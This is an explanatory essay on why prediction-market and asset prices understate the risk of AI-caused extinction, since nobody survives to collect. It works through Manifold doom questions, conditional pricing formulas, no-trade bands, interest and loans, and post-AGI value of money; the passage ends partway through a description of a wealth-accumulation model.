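# How the risk of AI catastrophe distorts forecasting markets, and how to bet and forecast around it

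## Event contracts and the futures in which they do not pay

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade event contracts. An event contract pays one dollar if a stated event happens (a YES contract) or if it does not happen (a NO contract), and nothing otherwise. Forecasters value these markets because a contract's price usually works as a running estimate of the event's probability. The price fails as an estimate of the risk that AI destroys humanity, because nobody would be alive to collect on a winning bet. Bets on AI going extremely well may have a milder form of this problem, because money might hardly matter to the winners by then. The same distortion affects share prices and interest rates, which are set by people who also care only about futures in which they can spend their money.

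### How trading sets a price

Every contract has resolution criteria, the rules for what counts as the event happening. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, describes a contract on whether Iran's leader Ali Khamenei would be out of power. Resignation, detention or any other loss of his position would count.

Suppose YES trades at 30 cents. One YES and one NO contract on the same event always pay a dollar between them, so NO costs about 70 cents. A trader who thinks the event has a 40% chance expects 40 cents from a YES contract that costs 30, so she buys YES and pushes its price up. Another trader, who thinks the chance is 20%, expects 80 cents from a NO contract that costs 70, so he buys NO and pushes the price of YES down. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances. If the traders know something about the subject and can profit from each other's mistakes, the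 price tends to be near the probability that their combined information supports, which is why people read 30 cents as "about 30%".

A contract's price is only a rough estimate of the event's probability, even in ordinary cases. Fees reduce small profits, a stake earns nothing while the contract is open, and richer traders have more influence on the price. Still, Manifold, a prediction market that runs mainly on play money, reports that its forecasts fall on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. Treating the price as a probability also assumes that a dollar is worth about the same to its holder whether or not the event happens. For a football match or an election, this is close enough to true that people usually leave it unstated.

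### Four futures

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but each forecast uses its own definition, which has to be stated. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster*, a survey of public forecasts on the forum LessWrong, warns that the criteria of one widely used AGI question do not exactly match what most people would call AGI. Transformative AI means AI that greatly changes economic growth or the chance that humanity survives. Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, and the fear behind most of the markets below is that a powerful, unaligned AI will cause one.

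A contract on whether humanity will go extinct before some date might trade at 10 cents for YES and 90 cents for NO. By that date, life may have continued as normal, a disaster may have struck that most people survived, humanity may have gone extinct, or successful AI may have brought abundance.

| Future at the deadline | YES holder (paid 10 cents) | NO holder (paid 90 cents) | Use of a dollar |
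|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary life | Loses 10 cents | Gains 10 cents | About the same as today |
| Survivable disaster | Loses 10 cents | Gains 10 cents, if the exchange still pays | Uncertain, but real |
| Extinction | Gains 90 cents on paper; nobody collects | Loses 90 cents; nobody feels the loss | None |
| Abundance | Loses 10 cents and may not care | Gains 10 cents and may not care | Perhaps very little |

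The YES column contains no gain that anyone could spend. A trader who cares only about profit therefore buys NO or stays away, even if she puts the chance of extinction at 40% when YES costs 10 cents. By her estimate YES has an expected payout of 40 cents, but all of it comes in futures without people, and in every future where she is alive she has lost her 10 cents. NO costs 90 cents for an expected payout of 60, yet it leaves her 10 cents ahead in every future where she can spend money. Where she loses the 90 cents, she would have had no use for them at the deadline anyway. A neighbour with the same motive who puts the chance at 1% also buys NO or stays away. With alarmed and unalarmed traders on the same side, the price of YES can be far below both the average trader's estimate and the most worried trader's. How far depends on how much money is worth in each future, which the pricing formula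 states exactly.

A YES holder can make spendable money only by selling before the deadline to someone more frightened. But the last buyer then holds a contract that cannot reward them, and a buyer who foresees this has less reason to pay much for it.

Survivable disasters cause much less trouble for event contracts. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* lists a Manifold question about whether at least a million deaths or $100 billion of damage will be directly attributable to AI before 2030, which stood at 32% when the survey appeared. Most people would survive such an event, so a trader who had predicted it could expect to be paid.

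Abundance affects other contracts more than it affects this one. Someone who bets that transformative AI will arrive by 2035 wins both in futures where it kills everyone and in futures where it makes everyone rich. The winnings are worthless in the first case and may be worth little in the second, though economists and forecasters dispute whether money would lose its importance.

Real contracts do not always follow this division. Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030* resolves NO if "at least one human is alive on Jan 1, 2030", where "human" means a biological one. It would therefore resolve NO if a few survivors lived under the permanent rule of a hostile AI, although by any reasonable standard humanity would have lost its future. The criteria specify only the conditions for NO. In the discussion below them, one user confirmed that human extinction should resolve the market YES,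 but could not promise that anyone would be able to resolve it. He suggested one exception, in which every person had moved from a biological body into a computer, so the market would resolve YES and the winners could collect.

### What the exchanges list

Polymarket and Kalshi, the best-known exchanges for real-money event contracts, do not appear to list one on human extinction. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) reports that the two handle billions of dollars a month, with roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume in sports and over 80% of Polymarket's in sports, cryptocurrency prices or elections. An extinction contract would be hard to trade because a market needs someone on each side, and everyone seeking a profit would want NO.

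Manifold does have such questions, because its users write their own. Its currency is mana, which people can buy with ordinary money and give to charity. They cannot withdraw it, according to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Using play money does not solve the problem, because mana, like dollars, is useless to people who have died.

Three users' questions on whether AI will "wipe out humanity" show the range of prices in June 2026. *Markets by Tripping* sets the deadline at 2040, *Markets by James Bills* at 2060, and *Markets by James Dillard* at 2100. The last column shows what a NO buyer would earn per year if humanity survives to the deadline, calculated from the price.

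| Wiped out before | Question by | Price of YES | Traders | Yearly return on NO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | Tripping | 8% | 476 | About 0.6% |
| 2060 | Bills | 12% | 209 | About 0.4% |
| 2100 | Dillard | 14% | 814 | About 0.2% |

These returns explain why traders have not pushed YES down to nearly zero, even though NO pays anyone who survives. The payout comes too late. Scrooge McDuck, a Manifold user who has written many questions on AI disasters, argues in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* that the wait makes even NO unappealing when other questions offer better yearly returns. Somebody who can earn 4% a year elsewhere would pay only about 6 cents today for a guaranteed dollar in 2100, and NO on Dillard's question costs 86 cents. Manifold has at times lent traders part of their stakes without interest, which makes the wait less of a drawback. Without such loans, a trader who cares only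 about profit has no good reason to hold either side to the end.

### Prices that behave like polls

The remaining traders want to register an opinion or have fun. Scrooge McDuck says that these markets "trade more like opinion polls", and a commenter on Kendiukhov's list of doom questions in *AI Doom Markets* called them "mana-weighted polls". The second description is more exact because an opinion poll counts each person once, whereas a trader with a large balance can move the price of these contracts a long way, and nobody with better judgement stands to gain much by moving it back.

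One sign of this appeared in the discussion of *Will humanity go extinct before 2030*, where a user noticed that its price was lower than that of a similar question about extinction by AI alone. The two prices are inconsistent as probabilities, since extinction by AI is one way of going extinct. On an ordinary subject, traders would close such a gap for profit. Suppose the broad question stands at 4 cents and the narrow one at 7. Buying YES on the broad question and NO on the narrow one costs 97 cents (4 plus 93), and the pair pays at least a dollar whatever happens. But the YES contract pays only after everyone is dead, so a self-interested trader doesn't buy it, and nothing raises the broad question's price to at least that of the narrow one.

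Thin trading can also produce contradictory prices, even on questions that don't involve extinction. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* reports a Manifold question on an AI disaster with at least 10,000 deaths at 56% and one on at least 1,000 deaths at 55%, although any disaster that meets the first threshold also meets the second. Each question had fewer than 15 traders. So a contradiction between two extinction prices is weak evidence for any particular cause. The lack of a payout after extinction mainly explains why such contradictions can last.

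A comparison with unpaid forecasts gives another reason for caution. Metaculus is a forecasting site where people earn reputation for accuracy instead of trading. The question that jzima (2017) opened there, on human extinction by 2100 from any cause, stood at 1% in November 2025. Seven months later, the price on Dillard's Manifold question about extinction by AI alone, with the same deadline to within a year or so, was 14%. The missing payoff alone should make the market price lower than the Metaculus forecast, but the price is many times higher, so differences in who takes part, or in how seriously they take the question, must outweigh the effect of the missing payoff. (Metaculus forecasters also need to survive to see their scores, so the 1% is not an undistorted benchmark either.) Manifold's good average record is not evidence for the 14%, because it comes from questions that have settled,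 and none has ever settled through human extinction.

### Questions cancelled before their date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher who thinks extinction by AI is highly likely, tried to fix the incentive with a Manifold question on whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2030. The question resolves "N/A" in 2027, meaning that Manifold cancels it and returns the traders' mana. Until then, any profit or loss shows up in a trader's balance. Someone who buys 100 YES shares at 12 cents and sells them at 20 makes 8 mana, whether or not AI later wipes out humanity. In practice, as *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* puts it, traders are betting on how the estimate will change. A question on extinction given superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 2030 copies this design and also settles early; the paper lists it at 32%.

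Cancellation lets YES buyers gain while they are alive, but it also removes the final payment that would reward a correct NO. If it reverses every trade, including completed sales, the seller can use the 8 mana for other bets in the meantime but loses them in 2027. The price then depends on what later traders will believe, or on what they will think others believe, so it can follow opinion quite well without being tied to the event itself.

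Manifold has run this question alongside an ordinary one with nearly the same title, "Will AI wipe out humanity before the year 2030?", written by another user, Martin Randall. In September 2024, a list of related questions on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* showed the ordinary version at 7% and the cancelled one at 12%. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* recorded 5% for the ordinary version and 13% for the cancelled one. The difference would measure the distortion only if the higher figures were what traders really think and the lower figures were the same beliefs reduced by the incentive to bet NO.

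The direction of the gap fits that explanation, and the two questions describe comparable events, but the people trading on them are much less comparable. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* suggests that people who share Yudkowsky's views may be more likely to find his question than Randall's, which would produce a gap even if both questions paid out in the same way. Those people might also be better informed about AI, so the higher price is not obviously the less accurate one. Separating the two explanations would require the same traders to bet on both versions, with comparable stakes in each. The gap of 5 to 8 points is therefore consistent with a real distortion, but it cannot be used to measure one.

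## What the price of a contract measures when some payouts are worthless

Manifold's paired questions cannot measure the distortion, but a short calculation shows how large it should be for a trader with given beliefs. The distortion depends on how likely she thinks each future is and how much a dollar would be worth to her in that future. For a contract on AGI, differences in what a dollar is worth can affect the price as much as the probabilities do.

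### The value of a dollar in each future

Economists handle this with the stochastic discount factor, M, which is the value today of one dollar delivered in a given possible future. If M is 0.7 in some future, a person who knew that future was coming would pay 70 cents now for a dollar delivered in it. M is called "stochastic" because it differs between futures and nobody knows in advance which one will come.

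In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) build M for a standard model of investors by multiplying three numbers. The first is a discount for impatience. The second is how much a little extra consumption would add to people's well-being at the later date, relative to what it would add today, and it is low if they have become rich. The third equals one while it still matters to people what assets they own, and zero from then on. Extinction sets the third number to zero, and so does an abundance in which everyone can consume without limit, because owning more would make no difference to anyone. The two outcomes therefore have the same effect on prices in this model.

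Finance textbooks usually assume that M is above zero in every future, since otherwise an investor could get for free a claim that pays out in some futures. Andrews and Farboodi also allow M to be zero. A claim that pays only after extinction can be free without benefiting the investor, because nobody could use the money.

The price of any claim is its payout times M, averaged over all futures in proportion to their probability. Take two claims, A and B, that pay on the same date. In a future where M is zero, the payout times M is zero for both, however large the payouts are on paper. Such futures add nothing to either average, and what remains of each average is the chance that M is above zero times the average over the futures where it is. That chance appears in both prices, so it cancels when one is divided by the other:

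price of A / price of B = E[M × A | M > 0] / E[M × B | M > 0]

Here E[…] means the average, and the bar means "given that". The ratio of the two prices depends only on people's beliefs about futures in which money has some value.

Now let A be a YES contract on an event E, and let B be a bond that pays one dollar on the same date in every future. Suppose also that a dollar is worth the same in all futures where it is worth anything. M then cancels too, which leaves

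price of YES / price of bond = P(E and money matters) / P(money matters) = P(E | money matters)

The bond represents the trader's alternative, which is to save her stake until the same date. If the exchange pays her the same interest as the bond, she can compare the contract's price directly with this ratio. The price is then her probability of the event given that money still matters when the contract pays, which can be far from her overall probability of the event.

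### A contract on AGI by 2035

Ana thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. If it arrives, she gives even odds that money will be useless by the time the contract pays, through extinction or through abundance. If it does not arrive, she expects money to matter as usual. Out of 100 equally likely futures, she therefore counts these:

| Future | Number out of 100 | Useful payout from YES | Useful payout from NO |
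|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, money useless | 25 | None | None |
| AGI, money matters | 25 | $1 | None |
| No AGI | 50 | None | $1 |

Money matters in 75 of these futures, and AGI has arrived in 25 of the 75. Ana's price for YES is therefore 25/75, or about 33 cents, even though she believes AGI has a 50% chance of arriving.

At 33 cents, YES earns her 67 cents in 25 futures and loses her 33 cents in 50, so she roughly breaks even. In the other 25 futures, YES also pays out, but the money is worthless to her. If the price rises to 40 cents, she buys NO for 60 cents. She then gains 40 cents in 50 futures and loses 60 cents in 25. Counting the other 25 as zero, her average profit across all 100 is 5 cents. An observer who took this trade as her forecast would conclude that she thought AGI less than 40% likely.

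The 33-cent price also depends on a dollar being worth as much in the 25 futures where AGI leaves money useful as in the 50 without AGI. If Ana expects to be so much richer in those 25 that a dollar is worth half as much to her, they count as 12.5, and the price falls to 12.5/62.5, or 20 cents. The price would rise above 33 cents if a dollar were worth more to her after AGI than without it.

### The size and direction of the correction

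Bayes' theorem gives the same answer without counting futures. Let X mean that money becomes useless before the contract pays, with extinction as the clearest case. The chance that E happens and money keeps its use is P(E) × (1 − P(X | E)). Dividing by the overall chance that money keeps its use gives the probability of E in the futures that count:

price = P(E) × (1 − P(X | E)) / (1 − P(X))

For Ana, this is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.75, or 33% again.

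The correction can also raise a price. Suppose a contract pays a dollar if a fair die comes up 4, 5 or 6, but the organiser cancels the bet and returns the stake if it comes up 1. Let p be the fair price. A buyer receives a dollar half the time, gets p back one time in six, and loses p on a 2 or a 3. The price is fair when p = 1/2 + p/6, which gives 60 cents, even though the event has a 50% chance. The formula gives the same price, 0.5 × (1 − 0) / (1 − 1/6) = 0.6. If a trader would have held her stake until the refund or the extinction anyway, either one leaves her no better or worse off than if she hadn't bet.

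In the die game, cancellation raises the price because it removes only losing rolls. In Ana's case, money becomes useless only in futures where YES would have won, so the price falls. The direction of the change depends on whether money is more likely to become useless if the event happens or if it doesn't. A danger that is equally likely either way has no effect. Suppose the die game has an additional 10% chance of cancellation, whatever the roll. The chance of cancellation is now 10% on a winning roll and 40% on a losing one, or 25% overall. The price is 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.75, which is still 60 cents. A trader who thinks an asteroid strike is equally likely with or without AGI can therefore ignore that risk when pricing the AGI contract.

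The correction is easier to do by hand with odds. The odds implied by the price are the odds of the event times a multiplier, which is the chance that money matters if the event happens divided by the chance that money matters if it doesn't. Ana's odds are 1 to 1 and her multiplier is 0.5/1, so the price corresponds to odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. The table below applies this to traders who, like Ana, think money always matters without AGI.

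| Chance that money is useless if AGI arrives | Price if belief is 10% | Price if belief is 50% | Price if belief is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 cents | 47 cents | 89 cents |
| 25% | 8 cents | 43 cents | 87 cents |
| 50% | 5 cents | 33 cents | 82 cents |
| 90% | 1 cent | 9 cents | 47 cents |

If an event has only a small chance of making money useless, the price hardly changes. Even with Ana's 50%, someone confident that AGI will arrive would still quote 82 cents. The distortion becomes overwhelming only when the event would almost certainly make money useless. A contract on extinction itself is the extreme case, where P(X | E) is 1 and the price is zero whatever anyone believes.

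### When the trader could spend her stake today

Ana's 33 cents depends on her otherwise keeping the money until 2035. Her savings would become useless in the same 25 futures as the contract, so she gives up nothing in those futures by betting. If she would otherwise spend the money on a holiday this year, she would enjoy the holiday in all 100 futures, so she gives up something in all of them by betting.

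If we ignore ordinary impatience, a useful dollar in 2035 is worth a dollar now. YES gives her a useful dollar in 25 futures out of 100, so she buys it only below 25 cents. NO gives her a useful dollar in 50 of the 100, so she buys it only below 50 cents, which is when YES costs more than 50 cents. When YES costs between 25 and 50 cents, she buys neither. In the ordinary theory, there is only one price at which a trader wants neither side. *Prediction Market FAQ*, an introduction on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts this price at the trader's probability.

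The width of Ana's no-trade band equals the chance that money becomes useless. A YES and a NO together pay a useful dollar in 75 futures out of 100, so she values the pair at 75 cents, but the exchange charges a dollar for it. The 25-cent difference is the gap between her two limits. For any event E, the lower limit is P(E and money matters), and the upper limit is one minus P(not E and money matters). Subtracting the lower from the upper gives one minus P(money matters), which is P(X).

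By the same reasoning, the trader who put the chance of extinction at 40%, with YES at 10 cents, buys NO if her stake would have stayed in savings anyway. If she would otherwise spend the money, NO is worth only 60 cents to her, less than the 90 cents it costs. Her no-trade band then covers YES prices from 0 to 40 cents, so she stays away.

The band can prevent trades between people who strongly disagree. Ben gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance and expects money to keep its value either way, so he buys NO whenever YES is above 20 cents. If Ana shared his view of money, they could trade at any price between 20 and 50 cents. But she buys YES only below 25 cents, so they can trade only between 20 and 25. If Ben's probability were 30%, they would not trade at all, even though their probabilities of AGI would differ by 20 percentage points. People may therefore disagree strongly about a contract that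 rarely trades.

### Delay without catastrophe

Waiting for a payout has a cost even for people who expect no catastrophe, and this widens the band further. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System*, an essay on the Manifold exchange, models this cost by multiplying later payoffs by a discount δ between 0 and 1. A YES contract on an event of probability p is worth δp instead of p, but the buyer pays the full price today. If Ana can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a dollar nine years from now is worth about 70 cents to her today. She would pay at most 18 cents for YES and 35 cents for NO, so her no-trade band runs from 18 to 65 cents.

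Delay alone affects both sides of a contract and pulls prices towards 50%. With δ at 0.9 and no risk of catastrophe, somebody who believes an event is 90% likely won't trade between 81 and 91 cents. At a belief of 10%, the band is 9 to 19 cents. Most of each band is on the side nearer to 50 cents. Long-dated contracts at extreme prices can therefore stay mispriced because correcting them isn't worth the wait. One example in the essay is a price of about 3% for the return of Jesus in 2026. Buying NO at 97 cents early in the year earns about 3%, which is less than some savings accounts pay.

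The two effects can oppose each other. If Ana thought AGI was only 10% likely, the catastrophe correction would lower her price to 5 cents, while delay would keep traders from correcting a market price well above that. So a low price for a frightening event isn't necessarily an underestimate.

### Loans and interest

A loan changes the calculation because a borrower does not repay it after a catastrophe. Suppose Manifold lends Ana her whole stake without interest and collects it when the contract settles. She can use the borrowed amount now, and she loses her stake only in futures where repayment matters. Her band then shrinks to a single price of 33 cents, like a saver's. If Manifold lends her half, the band runs from about 29 to 43 cents. Betting informally with a friend, without a deposit, has the same benefit as a full loan.

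Manifold's free loans have worked more slowly. According to the essay, the exchange lent traders 1% of their remaining stake each day, to be repaid at settlement. In the essay's example, a trader who discounts payoffs by 1% a day bets 100 mana on a fair coin, and the bet settles in a week. The bet is worth −6.8 mana to her without loans and −6.6 with them. The loans hardly help because only about 7 mana comes back before the week is over.

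Loans would help much more over nine years. At 1% a day, about 97% of a stake returns within the first year, so a trader gives up most of her mana for months instead of until 2035. *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments* (2026), a post by a Manifold user, makes the general point that with daily loans, how long a stake is unavailable depends on the speed of lending, not on how far away settlement is. Ana would then trade at prices fairly close to 33 cents, as long as the loans continued.

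Manifold's *New financial system* (2026) caps a trader's loans at 100% of her net worth. One user pointed out in the comments that such a cap, without interest on stakes, pushes people towards short-term questions, because they can profit from the same borrowing capacity several times over. Manifold also introduced margin loans, available at any time, which cost 0.03% a day, or about 11.6% a year with compounding. Over nine years, a borrower would owe roughly 2.7 mana for each one borrowed. Even if Ana counts on a 25% chance of never repaying, she expects to repay about 2 mana for each one borrowed, so she would not use such a loan to hold an AGI contract to 2035.

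Interest on stakes compensates traders for waiting. In the essay's coin example, paying 1% of the stake each day raises the value of the bet from −6.8 mana to −0.07. Real-money exchanges have chosen this method. When Kalshi introduced interest on open positions, at 4.05% a year, it told customers that they no longer had to choose between earning interest and trading. The rate is variable, and a Kalshi help page lists it as 3.50%. Polymarket has offered a variable 4% on certain contracts, "to keep long-term pricing accurate". Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket's Long-Term Problem*, a post on a trading blog, says that holding a long-term position is rational only with such payments.

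For Ana, though, 4% interest offsets only the ordinary cost of waiting. Her band shrinks from 18–65 cents to roughly 25–50, and the remaining width comes from the possibility of catastrophe. No single rate removes this distortion for traders who disagree about the chance of catastrophe. Eliminating it for Ana would take about 7%, which would overpay everyone who doesn't share her fears. Ben could buy YES and NO together for a dollar and earn 7% without taking any view on AGI.

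Users can exploit interest on positions by creating questions whose answer is certain. In the discussion of *Margin loans are good, and complement interest payments*, one user said he would open a long-term question called "resolves YES" and keep nearly his whole balance in it. Manifold paid 5% a year on positions in January 2026, then withdrew the payments, partly because more users than expected were inventing questions to collect them. *Margin loans are good* adds that interest cannot fully compensate skilled traders, because they give up the profit from their next good bet, which may be much higher than any savings rate.

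### The date of the payout

A catastrophe affects the price in this way only if it happens before traders can use their winnings. Suppose the US president has a button that launches every nuclear missile three weeks after he presses it. Traders give a 50% chance that he presses it this year, and a 10% chance that everyone dies if he does. If the contract pays as soon as he presses the button, winners have three weeks to spend their money, so the risk of death doesn't affect the price and YES should cost about 50 cents. If the exchange instead pays everyone three weeks after the deadline for pressing, winners who die in the launch never collect. The price is then the chance that he presses the button given that traders survive, which is 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.95, or about 47 cents.

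Ana's contract works the same way. She gives even odds that AGI will have made money useless by the date the contract pays. If the exchange settled within days of an announcement that AGI had arrived, and she expected any catastrophe to take years, her price would be close to 50 cents.

Most contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi run for a year or less, which leaves little time for X to happen. One example is a contract on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before the end of the year, trading at 9 cents. Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced chips, so a war would slow AI development. Suppose that, without special disruption, AGI has a 15% chance of arriving this year, and that if it does, it has a 20% chance of causing extinction within the year. P(X) is then 3%. If an invasion would cut the chance of AGI this year to 1%, P(X | E) is 0.2%. The correction is 0.998/0.97, which raises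 the price by about 3%, from 9 cents to about 9.3. Fees and ordinary mistakes about the chance of war could easily be larger, even though the assumed risk of extinction within one year is high.

Even the direction of such a correction can be hard to judge, because P(X | E) depends on everything the event is evidence of. An AI safety law passed in November could hardly prevent an extinction in December, but its passage might indicate a careful government that had already made other dangers less likely, which would raise the price of YES. It might equally indicate that legislators had seen something alarming, which would lower the price.

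### Death, heirs and currencies

Extinction is a simple case because it makes money useless to everyone. In other disasters, M can be zero for one trader but not for another. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a plague kills half of humanity, and a trader who cares nothing for her heirs gives it a 2% chance. If the plague happens, she has an even chance of dying, so YES is worth only about 1 cent to her. A trader with the same forecast who wants his children to collect the winnings might pay the full 2 cents or more.

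The currency of the payout matters too. An Australian who expects her government to keep working after a nuclear war may still have a use for Australian dollars, but the large exchanges pay in US dollars or digital tokens tied to them. She may therefore buy less YES on a nuclear war than her beliefs would suggest, even if she is confident of surviving. The price on an exchange combines the bets of people with different values of M, so the formula, though exact for each trader, only approximates the market price.

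### Why a price cannot reveal the risk

It is tempting to run the formula backwards and read the chance of catastrophe from a price. But a single price cannot determine both P(E) and P(X | E). If money always matters without AGI, each of the following pairs gives a price of 33 cents:

| Belief in AGI by 2035 | Chance that money is useless if AGI arrives |
|---|---|
| 33% | 0% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% |
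| 80% | 87.5% |

A person who expects AGI to be harmless and fairly unlikely could quote the same price as one who thinks AGI is likely and nearly certain to make money useless. The price does set a lower limit on a trader's probability of AGI. A 33-cent price implies a probability of at least 33%, as long as money is at least as likely to matter without AGI as with it, and a dollar is worth no more after AGI. To separate the probability of AGI from the chance that it would make money useless, an observer has to learn one of them another way, such as by asking the traders.

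Changes in price are a little more informative. US government bond yields fell around major AI releases, and Andrews and Farboodi study the price ratio between ordinary and inflation-protected bonds that pay on the same date. Extinction would make both worthless, so if the only change were that investors feared it more, both prices would fall in the same proportion and the ratio would not change. The ratio did change for the longer-dated bonds, so they conclude that a change in the chance of M being zero cannot be the whole explanation.

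That inference holds only if the new fear applies equally to all the futures where money had mattered. If Ana raises her estimate of the chance that AGI would make money useless from 50% to 75%, her price for the AGI contract falls from 33 cents to 20, even though she still gives AGI a 50% chance. The added danger affects only futures with AGI, so they become a smaller share of the futures where money still matters. Similarly, if investors came to fear extinction mainly in futures that would have had high inflation, the ratio of the two bond prices could change without any other news.

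### The anthropic shadow

This effect is easily confused with the anthropic shadow, a related idea in the study of extinction risk. If an asteroid large enough to kill everyone had struck in the past, nobody would be here to find the crater. The anthropic shadow is the set of such unobservable histories. Several authors claim that it biases estimates of risk from the historical record, much as studying only surviving companies gives too favorable a picture of business. Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that there is no such bias.

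The pricing effect does not depend on the outcome of this dispute, which concerns what people should infer from past disasters. Even if Ana's 50% is the best possible estimate from the evidence, she would still pay only 33 cents for YES because of what money can do for her in 2035. If the other side in the dispute is right, the historical record makes some risks look too small, and traders who rely on it would underestimate P(X) before applying the formula.

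## Whether money would still matter if AI goes well

Ana's even odds that AGI would make money useless combined two futures, extinction and abundance. Suppose she thinks that if AGI arrives, there is a 30% chance of extinction, a 20% chance of abundance, and a 50% chance that money works much as it does now. A dollar is worthless after extinction, but people disagree about what it would be worth in abundance. Her price can change by almost 20 cents depending on which value she assumes.

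A dollar has a weight of 1 in an ordinary future, with or without AGI, and a weight of w in abundance. Ana puts AGI at 50%, so 50 futures out of 100 have no AGI. Of the 50 with AGI, 15 end in extinction, 10 in abundance, and 25 in ordinary life. If she would otherwise keep her stake in savings, the pricing formula makes YES worth (25 + 10w) / (75 + 10w).

| Weight of a dollar in abundance | Weighted futures where YES pays | All weighted futures | Price of YES |
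|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75 | 33 cents |
| 1 | 35 | 85 | 41 cents |
| 3 | 55 | 105 | 52 cents |

At a weight of 2.5, the price would equal her belief of 50%, because a dollar would then have the same average weight with AGI as without it (0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1). Below 2.5, her price understates the chance of AGI, and above 2.5 it overstates it. If she did not fear extinction and moved those 15 futures to ordinary life, any weight above 1 would push the price above her belief.

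### The case that an extra dollar would add nothing

Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to consumption, so a person who consumes ten times as much gets a tenth of the benefit from it. If AI raised Ana's consumption by 30% a year for nine years, she would consume between ten and eleven times as much as now. The weight of a dollar would be about 0.09, and her price would be 34 cents. So her price can be close to the bottom of the range even if money is still somewhat useful to her.

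The weight reaches zero only if she has nothing left to want. A commenter on L Rudolf L's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) argues that living in a nice house instead of a cheap apartment makes a real difference to someone's life today, but a person with a planet full of superintelligent servants could do little that the owner of half a planet couldn't. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* similarly argues that if robots can do every job, they can provide everyone with food, clothing and any service, so it may not matter who owns them.

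This claim is narrower than the slogan that money won't matter. L Rudolf L rejects the slogan, partly because prices carry information between people who trade, so money should survive unless a single AI plans the whole economy. But people could use money every day and still have no good use for one more dollar. Another commenter says the economy may well have money, and that by the slogan he means that saving it now to spend after AGI is a bad strategy.

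OpenAI once gave its investors a version of this argument. A notice on its website advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it might prove "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". heise online's *Investments are donations* points out that the company gave this as the reason investors might not get their money back, instead of the usual risk of business failure. OpenAI's structure at the time also gave them an ordinary reason to expect less, since it capped their earnings and passed any surplus to a nonprofit. The notice is weak evidence for a weight of zero, because OpenAI claimed only that the role of money was hard to predict, and a company has legal reasons to warn investors about remote possibilities.

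By June 2026 the warning had disappeared from OpenAI's *Our structure*. Under the arrangement announced in October 2025, all shareholders own ordinary stock that gains in proportion to the company's value. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The warrant is valuable only if shares still matter around 2040, though the Foundation loses little by holding it if they don't.

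### What would stay scarce

Robots can't make more of some things. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, imagine quadrillionaires bidding for the world's most beautiful beach. Social rank is also scarce, because one person can rise only if another falls. Stratechery argues that people judge their lives by comparison with others, and predicts that they will keep paying for human art, company and performance even when machines do the same things better. If so, people would still have reasons to earn and spend money after their material needs were met.

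Ordinary land is a weaker example than it seems. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5% of world income, and expect that share to stay low for a long time. They note that the price of a median American house, $411,000, buys over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Resource owners' share would presumably approach 100% if robot factories and solar panels eventually filled the world.

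Energy could matter to individuals sooner. A commenter responding to L Rudolf L would spend extra money on usable energy so that he could live twice as long at the same standard of living. Another expects people to pay for greater intelligence or better health, which money can buy only to a limited extent today. People might never have enough of these things. If galaxies are for sale, someone who wants to decide what happens to distant ones also has a use for every extra dollar, while someone who wants a comfortable home and time with friends may have no use for more money. These two people could reasonably value an extra dollar very differently in a world of abundance.

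### Wealth held when AI arrives

A dollar could even be worth more after AGI than before, if the wealth people hold at the transition determines what they receive afterwards. Trammell and Patel explain that capital today needs workers to use it. A third hammer adds little to the output of a worker with two hands, so when the rich accumulate more capital, the return on it falls and wages rise, which has kept inequality from growing without limit. If robots can replace workers, more robots remain useful without more people, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital. Unless governments redistribute wealth, those owners will be the people who were richest at the start and who save and invest most effectively.

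People without capital would have little chance to catch up by working. Trammell and Patel say that a family that spent its fortune could essentially never recover it. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) considers a harsher possibility, in which people who had few savings before the transition could not support themselves after it. An extra dollar could be worth much more to those people than it is today. A generous public income would remove most of their need for savings, so the weight a trader gives to money in this future also depends on what the trader expects governments to do.

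### Maresca's model of the race for wealth

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, quantified a similar idea. Households in his model choose each year how much to consume and save. They can save in capital, which firms use for production, or in bonds, which are loans between households. They don't know when transformative AI will arrive, but they all agree on how likely it is to arrive in any given year.

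When it arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year, and AI replaces all human labour. The total amount of labour stays the same, so the wages that workers used to earn go to the households that control the AI. Each household's share depends on the capital it holds at that moment:

AI labour of household i = (kᵢ / K)^λ / average of (k / K)^λ over all households

Here kᵢ is the household's capital, K is the average household's capital, and a result of 1 means an equal share. The parameter λ (lambda) sets how much wealth matters. If λ is 0, everyone gets the same amount. If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer than another gets 10% more AI labour. If λ is 2, a household that is twice as rich gets four times as much.

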